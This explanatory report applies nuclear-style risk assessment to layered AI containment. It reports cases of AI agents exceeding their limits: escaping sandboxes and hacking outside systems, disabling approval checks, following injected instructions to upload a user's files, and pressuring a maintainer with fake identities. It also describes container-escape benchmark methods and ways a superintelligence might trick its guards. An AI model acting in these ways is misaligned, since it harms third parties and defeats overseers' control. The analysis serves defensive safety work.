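# Probability of containment breach in layered AI containment and the effect of common-cause failures

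## The layers around an AI system and the meaning of a breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their isolated test machines, reached the public internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and gained full administrator control of at least one machine.

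An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that it uses to work through a task over many steps. Containment is the set of technical and human barriers that keep the agent's actions inside a permitted environment, and each barrier is a layer. Developers use several layers because they do not trust any single one. One way to estimate the chance that the agent gets out is to multiply the layers' failure probabilities. The result is usually very small, but its accuracy depends on whether the layers fail independently.

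### What each layer does

Sources list the layers differently. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) recommends sandboxing, access control, sanitizing inputs and outputs, and logging with monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) groups all the layers into monitoring, alignment and security measures. For an agent that runs code, the stack typically consists of machine isolation, network controls, limits on credentials and permissions, monitoring backed by people, and restraint trained into the model.

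Isolation comes first because an agent that writes and runs code needs a computer to run it on. Developers give it a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with explicit limits. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists among those limits a restricted view of the files, bounded network access and no credentials unless someone grants them. A sandbox is usually either a container, which walls off a group of processes but shares the kernel (the core of the operating system) with its host, or a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them, so the system it describes gives every job its own small virtual machine. Both kinds of sandbox should stop the code inside from accessing the host or neighbouring sandboxes, but *Airlock* (2026) cites cases in which agents escaped from containers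 and virtual machines through wrong settings and bugs.

Many sandboxes keep some route out because an agent may have to install software or look something up. Egress control is the set of rules and equipment that restricts which outside addresses the sandbox can reach. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the ways to attack AI agents, recommends a strict version that refuses all outbound traffic by default and then opens a few vetted destinations through a proxy, a relay that passes or rejects each request. This layer should keep data from leaving and keep the agent away from other people's machines. Its weak point is the destinations it allows. *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 engineering post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a case in Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work. The list of allowed addresses included Anthropic's own service,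 which the product needs to function. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. The sandbox worked as designed, but Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account at that allowed address. Anthropic now treats allowing an address as granting the agent every function it can reach there.

Isolation and egress control also depend on each other. In a post on sandboxing for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic explains that without network limits a compromised agent could send out the user's login keys, and that without file limits it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. The failure of one layer can therefore change the probability that another fails.

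Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove an identity to another system, and permissions determine what that identity may do. With limits on both, an agent that reaches an off-limits machine should still be unable to log in or change anything. In Claude Cowork, the user's credentials stay on the host, outside the virtual machine, which holds only a token for the current session, which Anthropic designed to be revocable on its own. In *Tracekit Box*, the sandbox contains a placeholder, and a proxy on the host substitutes the real credential only for exact destinations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) treats such limits as the backstop if monitoring fails. However, a developer can limit only the credentials it has issued, and the agents that entered Hugging Face used keys that other people had left exposed on the internet.

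Monitoring records what the agent does and raises an alarm. The other technical layers block actions themselves, but monitoring depends on somebody responding to the alarm in time. In the system OpenAI described in August 2026, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces concerning activity. For a likely violation of a critical boundary, the system pages the responsible teams, who should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent that needs only 15 minutes could therefore finish before anyone intervened, even if all these targets were met.

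People can also approve actions before the system takes them. Claude Code originally asked the user before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of the requests and paid less attention to each as the number grew. The high approval rate suggests that the human check was weaker in practice than in theory, but it is not a miss rate, since most of the requests were presumably harmless. Strengthening one layer can also weaken another. For example, the virtual machine that confines Claude Cowork also hides Cowork's activity from the security software that companies run on their employees' computers.

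The remaining barrier is the model's own restraint, which developers produce through training and support with standing instructions and with classifiers, small models that flag dangerous requests. Anthropic notes that, unlike the other layers, these measures influence what an agent tends to do without changing what it is able to do. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that, among ordinary setup steps, asked it to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, there was nothing abnormal for the model's defences to detect, and only a block on the outgoing traffic or on access to the file would have helped. Developers also sometimes remove part of this barrier on purpose. OpenAI ran its July tests without the classifiers it uses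 in its products, to measure the models' full capability.

An attempt is one occasion on which the AI system tries to act outside its permitted environment. Restraint mostly affects how often attempts happen, while the other four layers affect what happens once an attempt is made. A calculation can therefore start from an attempt, assume that restraint has already failed, and count only those four layers.

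### Breaches, near misses and harmless failures

A containment breach happens when the AI system acts on a system outside the permitted environment before anyone stops it. This definition does not depend on the AI system's goal or on how it got out. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares three sets of incidents that differ on these points. OpenAI's agents defeated a boundary. Models from Anthropic and Google, in separate tests, had a live internet connection that their test environments should not have offered. Google's model, Gemini, entered the systems of three real organisations, using a guessed password in one case and publicly exposed credentials in the other two. Google said that the model mistook the sites for part of the test and stopped in all three cases. Raftari points out that the model stopped after gaining access, so containment had already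 failed, although stopping may have limited the damage.

The outside system can belong to the organization running the AI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into OpenAI's own internal systems. Those systems were outside the environment where the agents had permission to act, so the intrusion would have counted as a breach even if Hugging Face had not been involved.

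A near miss is an attempt that defeats at least one layer but ends without any action on an outside system. A harmless failure is a layer not working without consequence, either because no attempt put it to use or because the action it missed stayed inside the permitted environment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives examples of both. The company had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it took unwanted actions, and then replayed some of those situations with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. One missed case was a harmless failure, in which the model started a second coding session with the approval checks switched off, although it could have done the job with them on. Another was a near miss, in which the model tried and failed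 to log in to computing instances that belonged to other employees. It counts as a near miss whatever its severity, because the monitoring missed the attempt and it failed for some other reason.

How a company classifies incidents affects its probability estimates. Near misses are direct evidence of how often particular layers fail, and a company that dismisses them as trivial loses that evidence. Harmless failures are even easier to overlook, because a filter that has stopped working looks much like one that has nothing to block.

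*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, proposes a broader count. It suggests that the US Congress ask companies how often an internal agent acted outside its authorised boundary, such as by obtaining credentials nobody issued to it, evading monitoring or changing its own permissions. Many such events would be near misses under the definition used here. The memo also mentions an episode in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, broke out of its sandbox because a simulated user had told it to, but did not then hack any third party. Whether that was a breach depends on where the testers had drawn the boundary of the permitted environment, so a breach probability has no definite meaning until someone has written that boundary down.

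### Failure probability, independence and common causes

The failure probability of a layer is the chance that it does not stop an attempt that reaches it. An alarm clock that stays silent on 2 of the 100 mornings it is set for has a failure probability of 0.02. Engineers call this the probability of failure on demand because it covers only the times when the layer is needed. A clock that is broken during a holiday, when no alarm is set, does not affect the figure. Because the probability is per attempt, the number of breaches in a year also depends on the number of attempts.

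A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. A commuter might have a 5% chance of arriving late on an ordinary day and an 80% chance given that her train has been cancelled. For containment, the useful conditional probability is the chance that the second layer fails given that the first has just failed. It can be far higher than the second layer's failure rate over all attempts, because the attempts that get past the first layer may well be the ones that are difficult to stop.

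Two layers are independent if the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. A flat bicycle tyre and an expired library card, for example, are independent for most practical purposes, because someone who discovers the first learns nothing about the second.

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more layers because of one shared cause. Suppose a traveller sets two alarm clocks and plugs both into the same wall socket. Even if both clocks are excellent, a power cut will silence them both, so the second clock doesn't help. A wind-up clock would have been a better second clock, even if it were a worse clock overall, because it doesn't need mains power.

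### A method from nuclear power

Probabilistic risk assessment calculates the probability of an accident from the probabilities of the events that lead to it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the landmark example, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. Commercial reactors had too short a record to estimate the probability of severe accidents directly, so the study team, under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked from failure data for pumps, valves and operators. They combined the data with event trees, which follow a starting event forward through the safety systems (*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the loss of reactor coolant as an example), and fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis found that the study had understated its uncertainties but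 thought the method sound. Interest grew after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and NASA began using the method seriously after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Chemical and other process plants use a simplified form, layer of protection analysis, which assigns each safeguard its own probability of failure on demand.

Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, apply this reasoning to AI agents. Their model multiplies the probabilities of five events: the agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score, escapes, obtains usable access, keeps it long enough to act, and goes undetected. They assume the input values and offer the results only for comparing one set of controls with another. They also note that, unlike a pump failure in older uses of the method, an agent's escape results from its pursuit of a goal, which can include looking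 for a way past the controls.

After the July breach, OpenAI called for "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls". Independence is the hardest of these requirements to meet. Suppose a system has four layers, each of which lets through one attempt in ten. Multiplying these rates gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one breach in 10,000 attempts. This multiplicative estimate is correct if the layers fail independently. But if the agent gets hold of a single administrator's key that opens all four layers on one attempt in a hundred, breaches happen about once in a hundred attempts, roughly a hundred times as often as estimated. Adding a fifth layer that the same key opens would barely change that rate.

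## How an event tree turns layers into a breach probability

An event tree follows a starting event through the safety layers in turn, splitting at each layer into a branch where the layer works and a branch where it fails. Each path ends in an outcome, called an end state, whose probability is the product of the probabilities along the path. For AI containment, the starting event is an attempt, and the end state of most interest is a breach.

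### Building the tree

An analyst first chooses the end states, because they determine how far the tree has to go. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for Offshore Applications* (Cross and Youngblood, 2018) gives the example of an oil well in which pressurized fluid has begun to rise up the hole. The tree can stop at the seabed valves, which either close the well or fail to, if the question is only whether an accident happens. Estimating how much oil escapes requires extending the tree through the underwater robot, the cap and the relief well that crews would try afterwards. A containment tree can likewise end at the breach or continue to what the agent did next. Continuing would distinguish a model that stopped after getting in, as Google's did, from one that carried on.

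The initiating event comes next. In the drilling guide, it is a frequency, such as the number of pressure surges per year, and every later event in the tree has a probability. For containment, multiplying the number of attempts per year by the breach probability per attempt gives the expected number of breaches per year.

The analyst then orders the layers by when they come into play, since the chance that a later layer works may depend on what happened earlier. She can leave out branches that no longer matter. For example, if isolation holds, the agent never reaches the egress control, so that path needs no further branches.

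A hypothetical system has four layers, with invented failure probabilities of 0.05 for isolation, 0.02 for egress control, 0.1 for credential limits and 0.1 for monitoring.

| End state | Calculation | Probability per attempt | Expected number in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation stops the attempt | 1 − 0.05 | 0.95 | 9,500 |
| Egress control stops it | 0.05 × 0.98 | 0.049 | 490 |
| Credential limits stop it | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.0009 | 9 |
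| Monitoring stops it | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.00009 | 0.9 |
| Breach | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |

The five probabilities add up to 1, as they must if the tree covers every possibility. A breach happens on one attempt in 100,000. The three rows above the breach row are near misses, about 500 in every 10,000 attempts, and operators can use them to test the tree without waiting for a breach. For example, the tree predicts that ten attempts in 10,000 will get past both isolation and egress control. An operator who logged a hundred in 10,000 would know that something in the tree was wrong.

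The tree puts monitoring last, although monitoring could stop the agent at any point. This simplification affects the near-miss rows but not the breach row, provided that the 0.1 is the chance that nobody steps in before the agent acts on an outside system. More importantly, the tree counts only breaches that defeat all four layers. In the Claude Cowork case, the files left through an address that the egress control allowed, while the sandbox worked as designed. An attempt of that kind needs its own tree with fewer layers, and its probability must be added to the 0.00001.

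### The chain rule

The 0.02 for egress control applies only to attempts that have already got past isolation. It is a conditional probability, and so is every later number on the path. Let A be the failure of isolation, B of egress control, C of credential limits and D of monitoring. Then:

P(breach) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

Multiplying conditional probabilities along a path is the chain rule of probability, and it holds whether or not the layers depend on each other. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, gives the rule for two events and shows that it reduces to P(A) × P(B) when A and B are independent, because P(B given A) then equals P(B). The multiplicative estimate extends this special case to four layers. The mistake is using each layer's overall failure rate where the conditional rate belongs.

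In Cross and Youngblood's practice example, the initiating event (INIT-EV) happens 0.1 times per unit of time. System A fails with probability 0.02, and systems B and C can then do its job together. Cross and Youngblood label the 0.03 for system C as its failure probability "given INIT-EV, failure of A, and success of B". If C fails too, the crew can still limit the damage, with a 0.05 probability of failing. The path in which A fails, B works, C fails and the crew succeeds has a frequency of 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.97 × 0.03 × 0.95, or about 0.000055 per unit of time. This product includes the probabilities that B works (0.97) and that the crew succeeds (0.95). If B fails, neither C nor the crew can change the outcome, so there is no need to consider them.

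Changing a single conditional probability can greatly change the result. Suppose that in half of its sandbox escapes, the agent in the invented system lands on the machine that enforces the network rules and can rewrite them. The probability that egress control fails, given that isolation has failed, is then 0.5 instead of 0.02. The breach probability becomes 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.00025, which is 25 times the earlier figure. Egress control might still stop 98% of forbidden traffic from inside intact sandboxes, so an engineer who tested it only there would not notice the problem.

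The conditional and multiplicative versions each need four numbers, but the conditional ones are harder to obtain. In the invented system, only one attempt in 20 reaches the egress control, one in 1,000 reaches the credential limits and one in 10,000 reaches monitoring, so data accumulates very slowly on how the last layers perform once the earlier ones have failed.

### Many attempts

The breach probability, p, applies to a single attempt. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.00001, that chance is about 9.5% over 10,000 attempts, 63% over 100,000, and almost 100% over a million. When n × p is small, it is a good approximation (10% in the first case).

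Ten thousand attempts may not be many for a large evaluation. Ozer and colleagues note that roughly 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message channel in the July incident, and ten attempts by each would total about 12,000. But those agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, so their attempts were hardly independent.

Dependence between attempts can raise or lower the chance of at least one breach. If one agent finds a way out and all the others can then use it, p rises during the test and 9.5% is too low. If breaches instead happen only when the system has some rare flaw, and almost every attempt then succeeds, a system with the same average p would go a long time without a breach and then have a great many together. The chance of at least one breach in 10,000 attempts would be below 9.5%, but the damage would probably be much worse when breaches did occur.

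### Fault trees and cut sets

An event tree includes each layer's failure but not its causes, so an analyst draws a fault tree for each layer. The layer's failure is at the top, and the faults that could produce it are below, down to basic events whose probabilities the analyst can estimate. Gates connect the levels. An AND gate requires all the faults below it to occur, and an OR gate requires at least one. According to Jahanian, fault trees date from 1961, when engineers used them to study a missile launch control system. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) adds that by 1971 NASA and aircraft manufacturers had tools that could also work for reactors.

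The top event needs a precise description. Cross and Youngblood consider "System A Fails" too vague, because a system can fail in several ways and only some of them matter to the analysis. A proxy that crashes and blocks all traffic has failed as software but still contains the agent. The top event for egress control should therefore be something like "fails to block a forbidden connection".

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this can happen in three ways:

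- An address on the allowed list passes traffic on to other addresses (0.012).
- The proxy has a flaw that the agent can exploit (0.006).
- Somebody has switched off the default block (0.05), and the automatic check that should notice this misses it (0.04).

The third way is an AND gate, and if its two faults are independent, its probability is 0.05 × 0.04, or 0.002. An OR gate joins the three ways, and adding their probabilities gives 0.02, the figure in the event tree. If the three ways are independent, the exact probability is slightly lower, at 0.0199, because the sum double-counts cases in which two of them occur together. Engineers call the sum the rare-event approximation, and Jahanian points out that it can only overestimate the probability.

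Each of the three ways is a minimal cut set, a set of faults that is sufficient to cause the failure but would not be if any fault were removed from it. The relaying address is a minimal cut set with one member, and the missing block and the faulty check form one with two members. A layer with many single-member cut sets is fragile because any one of those faults defeats it.

Cut sets also show where improvements would help. Jahanian works through a safety device with three sensors, a logic unit, a relay and two valves. It has seven minimal cut sets, each a pair of faults, and a failure probability of about 0.000045. The failure of both valves accounts for about 95% of that probability, so better sensors would make almost no difference. The figure for the valves comes from squaring the failure probability of one valve, so nearly the whole result depends on the assumption that two identical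 valves, tested on the same schedule, fail independently.

Software can combine the fault trees with the event tree and list the cut sets for the whole accident. In the drilling guide, Cross and Youngblood print a sample of five cut sets out of 10,551. All five include the driller failing to notice the pressure surge or to act on it in time, while the later safeguards differ from one cut set to the next.

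The combined list can also reveal a dependence that analysts would miss if they examined each layer separately. Suppose one proxy in the invented system both inserts the real credentials into outgoing requests, as in Tracekit Box, and enforces the egress rules. A flaw in that proxy then appears in two fault trees, one for egress control and one for credential limits. The software counts the flaw once and produces a cut set with three members: isolation fails, the proxy has the flaw, and monitoring fails. The probability of this cut set is 0.05 × 0.006 × 0.1, or 0.00003, which is three times the estimate for all breaches in the original tree. Cross and Youngblood remark that if the branches of an event tree were independent, analysts could simply multiply their probabilities and would have less reason to examine what is inside each branch.

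Sometimes systems depend on each other in a loop. On a drill ship, for example, seawater helps cool the generators, and the generators power the seawater system. Risk software treats such a loop as a modelling error, so the analyst has to decide where to cut it. Isolation and egress control also depend on each other, so they pose the same problem.

A fault tree includes only the faults its analysts thought of. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* identifies this as the main reason classical risk assessment suits AI poorly. The method assumes analysts can specify in advance how a system will fail, which is reasonable for a pump but much less so for a language model in an open-ended environment.

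### The five-stage model of Ozer, Erenay and Berber

Ozer and colleagues published the most detailed attempt so far to apply this approach to an AI breach. They based their model on the July incident. It is an event tree with one path of interest, which leads through the five stages to an external incident. The probability of each stage depends on the agent and on the strength of the controls.

| Stage | What happens | Log-odds |
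|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score | −3.0 + 1.7 × capability + 1.3 × reward pressure + 1.1 × task difficulty |
| Containment escape | It reaches a path outside its assigned range | −2.2 + 2.1 × capability + 1.4 × isolation weakness |
| Usable access | The path yields credentials or the power to run code | −2.5 + 1.7 × capability + 1.8 × credential weakness |
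| Persistence | It keeps the access long enough to continue | −2.4 + 1.4 × capability + 1.1 × monitoring weakness |
| Detection failure | Monitoring and authorization fail before any outside effect | −1.4 + 2.3 × monitoring weakness + 1.2 × authorization weakness |

The logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)), converts each result into a probability. For instance, log-odds of 0 become 0.5, and log-odds of −2 become 0.12.

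The inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 drawn from Beta distributions, whose two parameters determine where most of the draws fall. Capability follows Beta(5,3), which averages about 0.63, and reward pressure and task difficulty follow Beta(4,3), which averages 0.57. A weak control's strength follows Beta(2,5), which averages 0.29. A strong control's strength follows Beta(7,2) or Beta(8,2), which average 0.78 and 0.80. The equations use a control's weakness, which is 1 minus its strength.

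In each run, the computer draws a set of inputs, calculates the five probabilities and then draws a yes or no for each stage. It counts an incident only if all five are yes. Ozer and colleagues ran this 100,000 times for each of four configurations. With weak controls throughout, 2.498% of the runs ended in an incident. Strong isolation alone reduced this to 1.868%, and strong monitoring alone to 1.093%. The layered configuration, in which all four controls were strong, reduced it to 0.301%, which is 88% lower than with weak controls.

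The distributions and coefficients are judgments, not fitted to data from real systems, so the percentages and their intervals apply only within the model. The interval for weak controls, 2.401% to 2.595%, measures only the random error from stopping at 100,000 runs. Ten million runs would make it a tenth as wide but would add no information about real agents.

Ozer and colleagues do claim the ranking, and they tested it by repeating the simulation 300 times with every coefficient multiplied by a random factor between 0.75 and 1.25. Layered controls had the lowest incident rate and weak controls the highest every time. They conclude that the ordering is "not an artifact of one specific coefficient choice".

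That is correct, but the ordering follows from the structure of the model. A reader can easily check this by hand by putting the average of each input into the equations and multiplying the five probabilities.

| | Weak controls | Isolation only | Monitoring only | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Containment escape | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Usable access | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
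| Persistence | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Detection failure | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Product | 2.14% | 1.46% | 0.95% | 0.23% |
| Simulation by Ozer and colleagues | 2.498% | 1.868% | 1.093% | 0.301% |

The order of the configurations can be worked out without simulation. All the weaknesses have positive coefficients, so a stronger control always lowers the probability of its stage. The layered configuration has four strong controls, each slightly stronger than the single strong control in the other configurations. Its last four stages are therefore less likely than the corresponding stages in any other configuration, which makes the product of its stage probabilities lower. By the same reasoning, weak controls had to rank last. Multiplying a coefficient by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25 never changes its sign, so only chance in the random draws could have changed the order in the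 300 repetitions.

The structure does not, however, require monitoring alone to do better than isolation alone. Monitoring does better because it appears in two equations, with coefficients of 1.1 and 2.3, while isolation appears in one, with a coefficient of 1.4. Swapping the two variables would reverse the result. Giving monitoring more weight may be sensible, but it is an assumption of the model. The size of the reduction, which ranged from 73.9% to 98.3% across the 300 repetitions, also follows from the model's assumptions.

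This model could not have shown that layering fails, because its equations don't allow for that result. They have no term for strengthening one control at the expense of another, although the virtual machine around Claude Cowork weakens companies' security software in this way. They also don't let one fault defeat several stages together. Ozer and colleagues acknowledge this second limitation, giving the example of a single misconfiguration that weakens isolation, credentials and monitoring. Adding such a shared cause would raise all four percentages, and the layered one by the largest proportion.

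The model contains a mild form of dependence. Capability appears in four of the five equations, so an agent that is good at escaping is also good at obtaining access and keeping it. This is the main reason the simulated percentages are roughly a sixth to a third higher than the products of the averages. It also explains why capability had the strongest correlation with incidents of any input, at 0.088, followed by monitoring weakness at 0.034.

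Ozer and colleagues argue from one comparison with real data that their simulated range is not off by orders of magnitude. In an experiment by Denison and colleagues, language models tampered with their own rewards in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.137%. This is weak support because the simulated figure for weak controls is about 18 times as high, and the trials measured reward tampering rather than escape from containment or intrusion into an outside system.

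The number of stages also affects the estimated breach probability. An analyst could split "usable access" into finding a key and the key working. Unless she gave the two parts higher probabilities to compensate, her estimate would fall, and the system would look safer although it had not changed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes the reverse problem in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. If every claim is necessary and analysts treat the claims as independent, each uncertain claim they add lowers the overall confidence, so a more thorough argument can look worse.

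The model is still useful for organizing what a developer would need to measure. Its assumptions are also unusually easy to inspect, since the equations fit on one page and the code is public. But it provides little evidence that layered containment works beyond the reasoning that went into it.

### Two models of losing control altogether

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, used the same kind of diagram, a fault tree, to model a global catastrophe caused by an AI far more intelligent than humans. The catastrophe occurs only if six conditions all hold: such an AI is possible, somebody builds a system that improves itself into one, containment fails, human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail, the AI does not make them safe itself, and nothing deters it from acting on them.

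In their model, containment also includes limits on how far the AI can improve itself. The branch closest to sandboxes and monitoring is the one in which the superintelligent AI escapes its confinement. It might persuade or trick the people guarding it, use a channel the designers overlooked, or pretend to malfunction so that somebody switches the confinement off.

Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities because they consider many of the parameters too uncertain without much more research. They also mark some gates "AND/OR?" where it is unclear which applies. Not knowing the gate type is more serious than not knowing an input. Two independent safeguards that each fail with probability 0.2 give a failure probability of 0.04 if both must fail and 0.36 if either failure is enough. The two gate types are also easy to mix up, as Barrett and Baum's description of the containment branch shows.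 They first write that containment fails if either the limits on self-improvement or the confinement of the resulting AI fails, but their next sentence requires both to fail.

A preprint from June 2026 estimates the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, using a diagram with a fault tree on one side of the event and an event tree on the other. It includes six threats, such as deceptive AI or malicious use, with starting probabilities between 0.10 and 0.20. Each threat has two or three barriers with failure probabilities between 0.40 and 0.65. The preprint multiplies each threat's starting probability by the failure probabilities of its barriers, then adds the six results, which gives 12.4% with the central values. It also repeats the calculation 1,000 times, drawing every input at random from a range around its central value, and gets a median of 12.8% with a 90% interval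 of 11.3% to 14.4%.

The interval is surprisingly narrow, given that the preprint cites expert estimates from 10% to 80% for loss of control over superintelligent systems and infers many of its inputs from sources that give no such number. The simulation draws its 23 inputs independently, so in any one run some are too high and others too low, and the errors largely cancel. This explains the narrowness more simply than the preprint's interpretation, which is that it shows consistency and robustness under the preprint's assumptions. If the experts were too optimistic or too pessimistic about everything, the errors would accumulate instead of cancelling. Setting all the inputs to the bottom of their stated ranges gives 4.3%, and setting them to the top gives 30.1%.

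The preprint's own sensitivity analysis is consistent with this. Moving only the six starting probabilities together from the bottom of their ranges to the top raises the breach probability from about 8.2% to 17.9%, and both values are well outside the 90% interval.

The interval also leaves out uncertainty about the model's structure. The preprint assumes that the barriers are independent, yet several appear under more than one threat. Techniques for keeping capable AI aligned and controls on computing power each appear under three. If such a technique did not work, it would fail under all three threats at once, but the model draws a separate value for each. Treating the threats as mutually exclusive matters much less. Allowing them to overlap, while keeping them independent, lowers the central figure only from 12.4% to 11.8%.

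## Where the failure probabilities come from

An event tree needs a failure probability for every layer. An analyst can estimate one by testing the layer, counting past incidents or asking experts. The figures for the four-layer system above (0.05, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.1) are invented, and a developer who wanted real ones would probably have to combine these methods.

### Tests and the rule of three

The most direct way to estimate a layer's failure probability is to attack the layer many times and count how often it fails. A count of zero is hard to interpret, because a layer that rarely fails can also pass a short test.

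Suppose a layer fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. After n such trials, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a layer stops 300 out of 300 attempts, the upper bound on its failure probability is about 1%.

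The event tree gave a breach probability of 0.00001 for the whole system. Demonstrating that directly would take about 300,000 trials without a breach. A system with exactly that probability would pass this test only one time in 20, so the true probability would have to be well below 0.00001 for the test to have much chance of success. A single breach would raise the number of trials needed to about 474,000.

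Testing the layers separately takes far fewer trials, but the result depends on assuming that the layers fail independently. Upper bounds of 0.05, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.1 need about 60, 150, 30 and 30 trials without a failure, or 270 in total. Under the independence assumption, the four bounds multiply to 0.00001, a bound that would take about a thousand times as many trials to establish by testing the layers together. The 270 trials don't test the assumption, because each one involves only a single layer.

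### SandboxEscapeBench

In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents can escape from containers. They work at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. Their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 tasks in which an agent with a command line inside a container must read a file on the machine outside it. That machine is a virtual machine with no known flaws, so an agent that escapes the container is still confined.

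The researchers planted a known weakness in every task. Some of these weaknesses are configuration mistakes, such as giving the container access to the controls of Docker, the software that runs it. Others are old bugs in the container software or the kernel. The agent is told to escape but not told which weakness is present, and nobody monitors it or tries to stop it. An expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 according to how long a security professional would need, and two other experts checked the ratings.

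Each model had five tries at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per try. The large models usually escaped at levels 1 and 2, where the tasks would take a professional less than half an hour. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of their tries, with a 95% interval of 26% to 56%. No model solved a task at level 4 or 5.

Five failures in five attempts are weak evidence that a model can't solve a task. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, but solving (1 − p)^5 = 0.05 exactly gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 45% on p, the model's chance of solving the task on each attempt.

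Some models also gave up before using up their token budgets. GPT-5.2 did so in 92% of its failed runs, and it succeeded less often overall than the older GPT-5 (27% against 50%). A trial in which the agent gives up early shouldn't count as a clean trial when the rule of three is applied to a determined agent.

The results were out of date within two months of publication, by which time Marchand and colleagues had tested several newer models and updated the paper. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five tries, including those at levels 4 and 5. In the 14 runs it failed, the sandbox had crashed and the agent could not continue. An analyst who had entered a figure near zero for the hardest weaknesses would have had to replace it.

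The newer models may have done better partly because they could use 100 million tokens per try, 40 times as many as before. In the original tests, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, and many runs cost only about a dollar. A failure probability for isolation therefore applies to a particular model and token budget, and a developer who changes either needs a new estimate.

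The benchmark also measures only part of the failure probability, because real sandboxes may not have the planted weaknesses. For known weaknesses, the failure probability is the chance that one is present times the chance that the agent exploits it. If one sandbox in ten had such a weakness and the agent exploited it half the time, isolation would fail on 5% of attempts, as in the invented system. A newer model that always exploited the weakness would double this to 10%, even if the sandboxes stayed the same.

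Someone would have to inspect real sandboxes to find out how often they have these weaknesses. Even then, the calculation would leave out previously unknown flaws, like the one OpenAI's agents used in July. During development, models also found four ways out that the benchmark's designers hadn't intended, including default login credentials on the virtual machine. Marchand and colleagues warn against reading their results as the likelihood that a defended system will be compromised.

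### Counting incidents

Incident counts don't rely on artificially planted weaknesses, but it is often unclear what they measure. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a hacking evaluation 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

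Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. A binomial interval shows how far chance alone could have moved that figure if the runs were independent and each had the same probability p. One common version, which includes every p within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/122) of 10/122, gives a 95% interval of 4.5% to 14.4%.

The 8.2% figure is closer to a rate of attempts, which an event tree needs for its starting event. Neither it nor its interval is a containment failure rate. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers. There was no general block on outside addresses that could have failed, and no agent escaped from its sandbox. For a developer, the figure is some evidence of how often these models' restraint failed during a difficult task under unusually permissive conditions.

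Incident rates also differed widely between models, so the 8.2% average is not a suitable estimate for any one of them. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with incidents, which is 21% of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, which is 3% of its 35 runs. The other five models had no such incidents in 44 runs between them, for which the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 7%.

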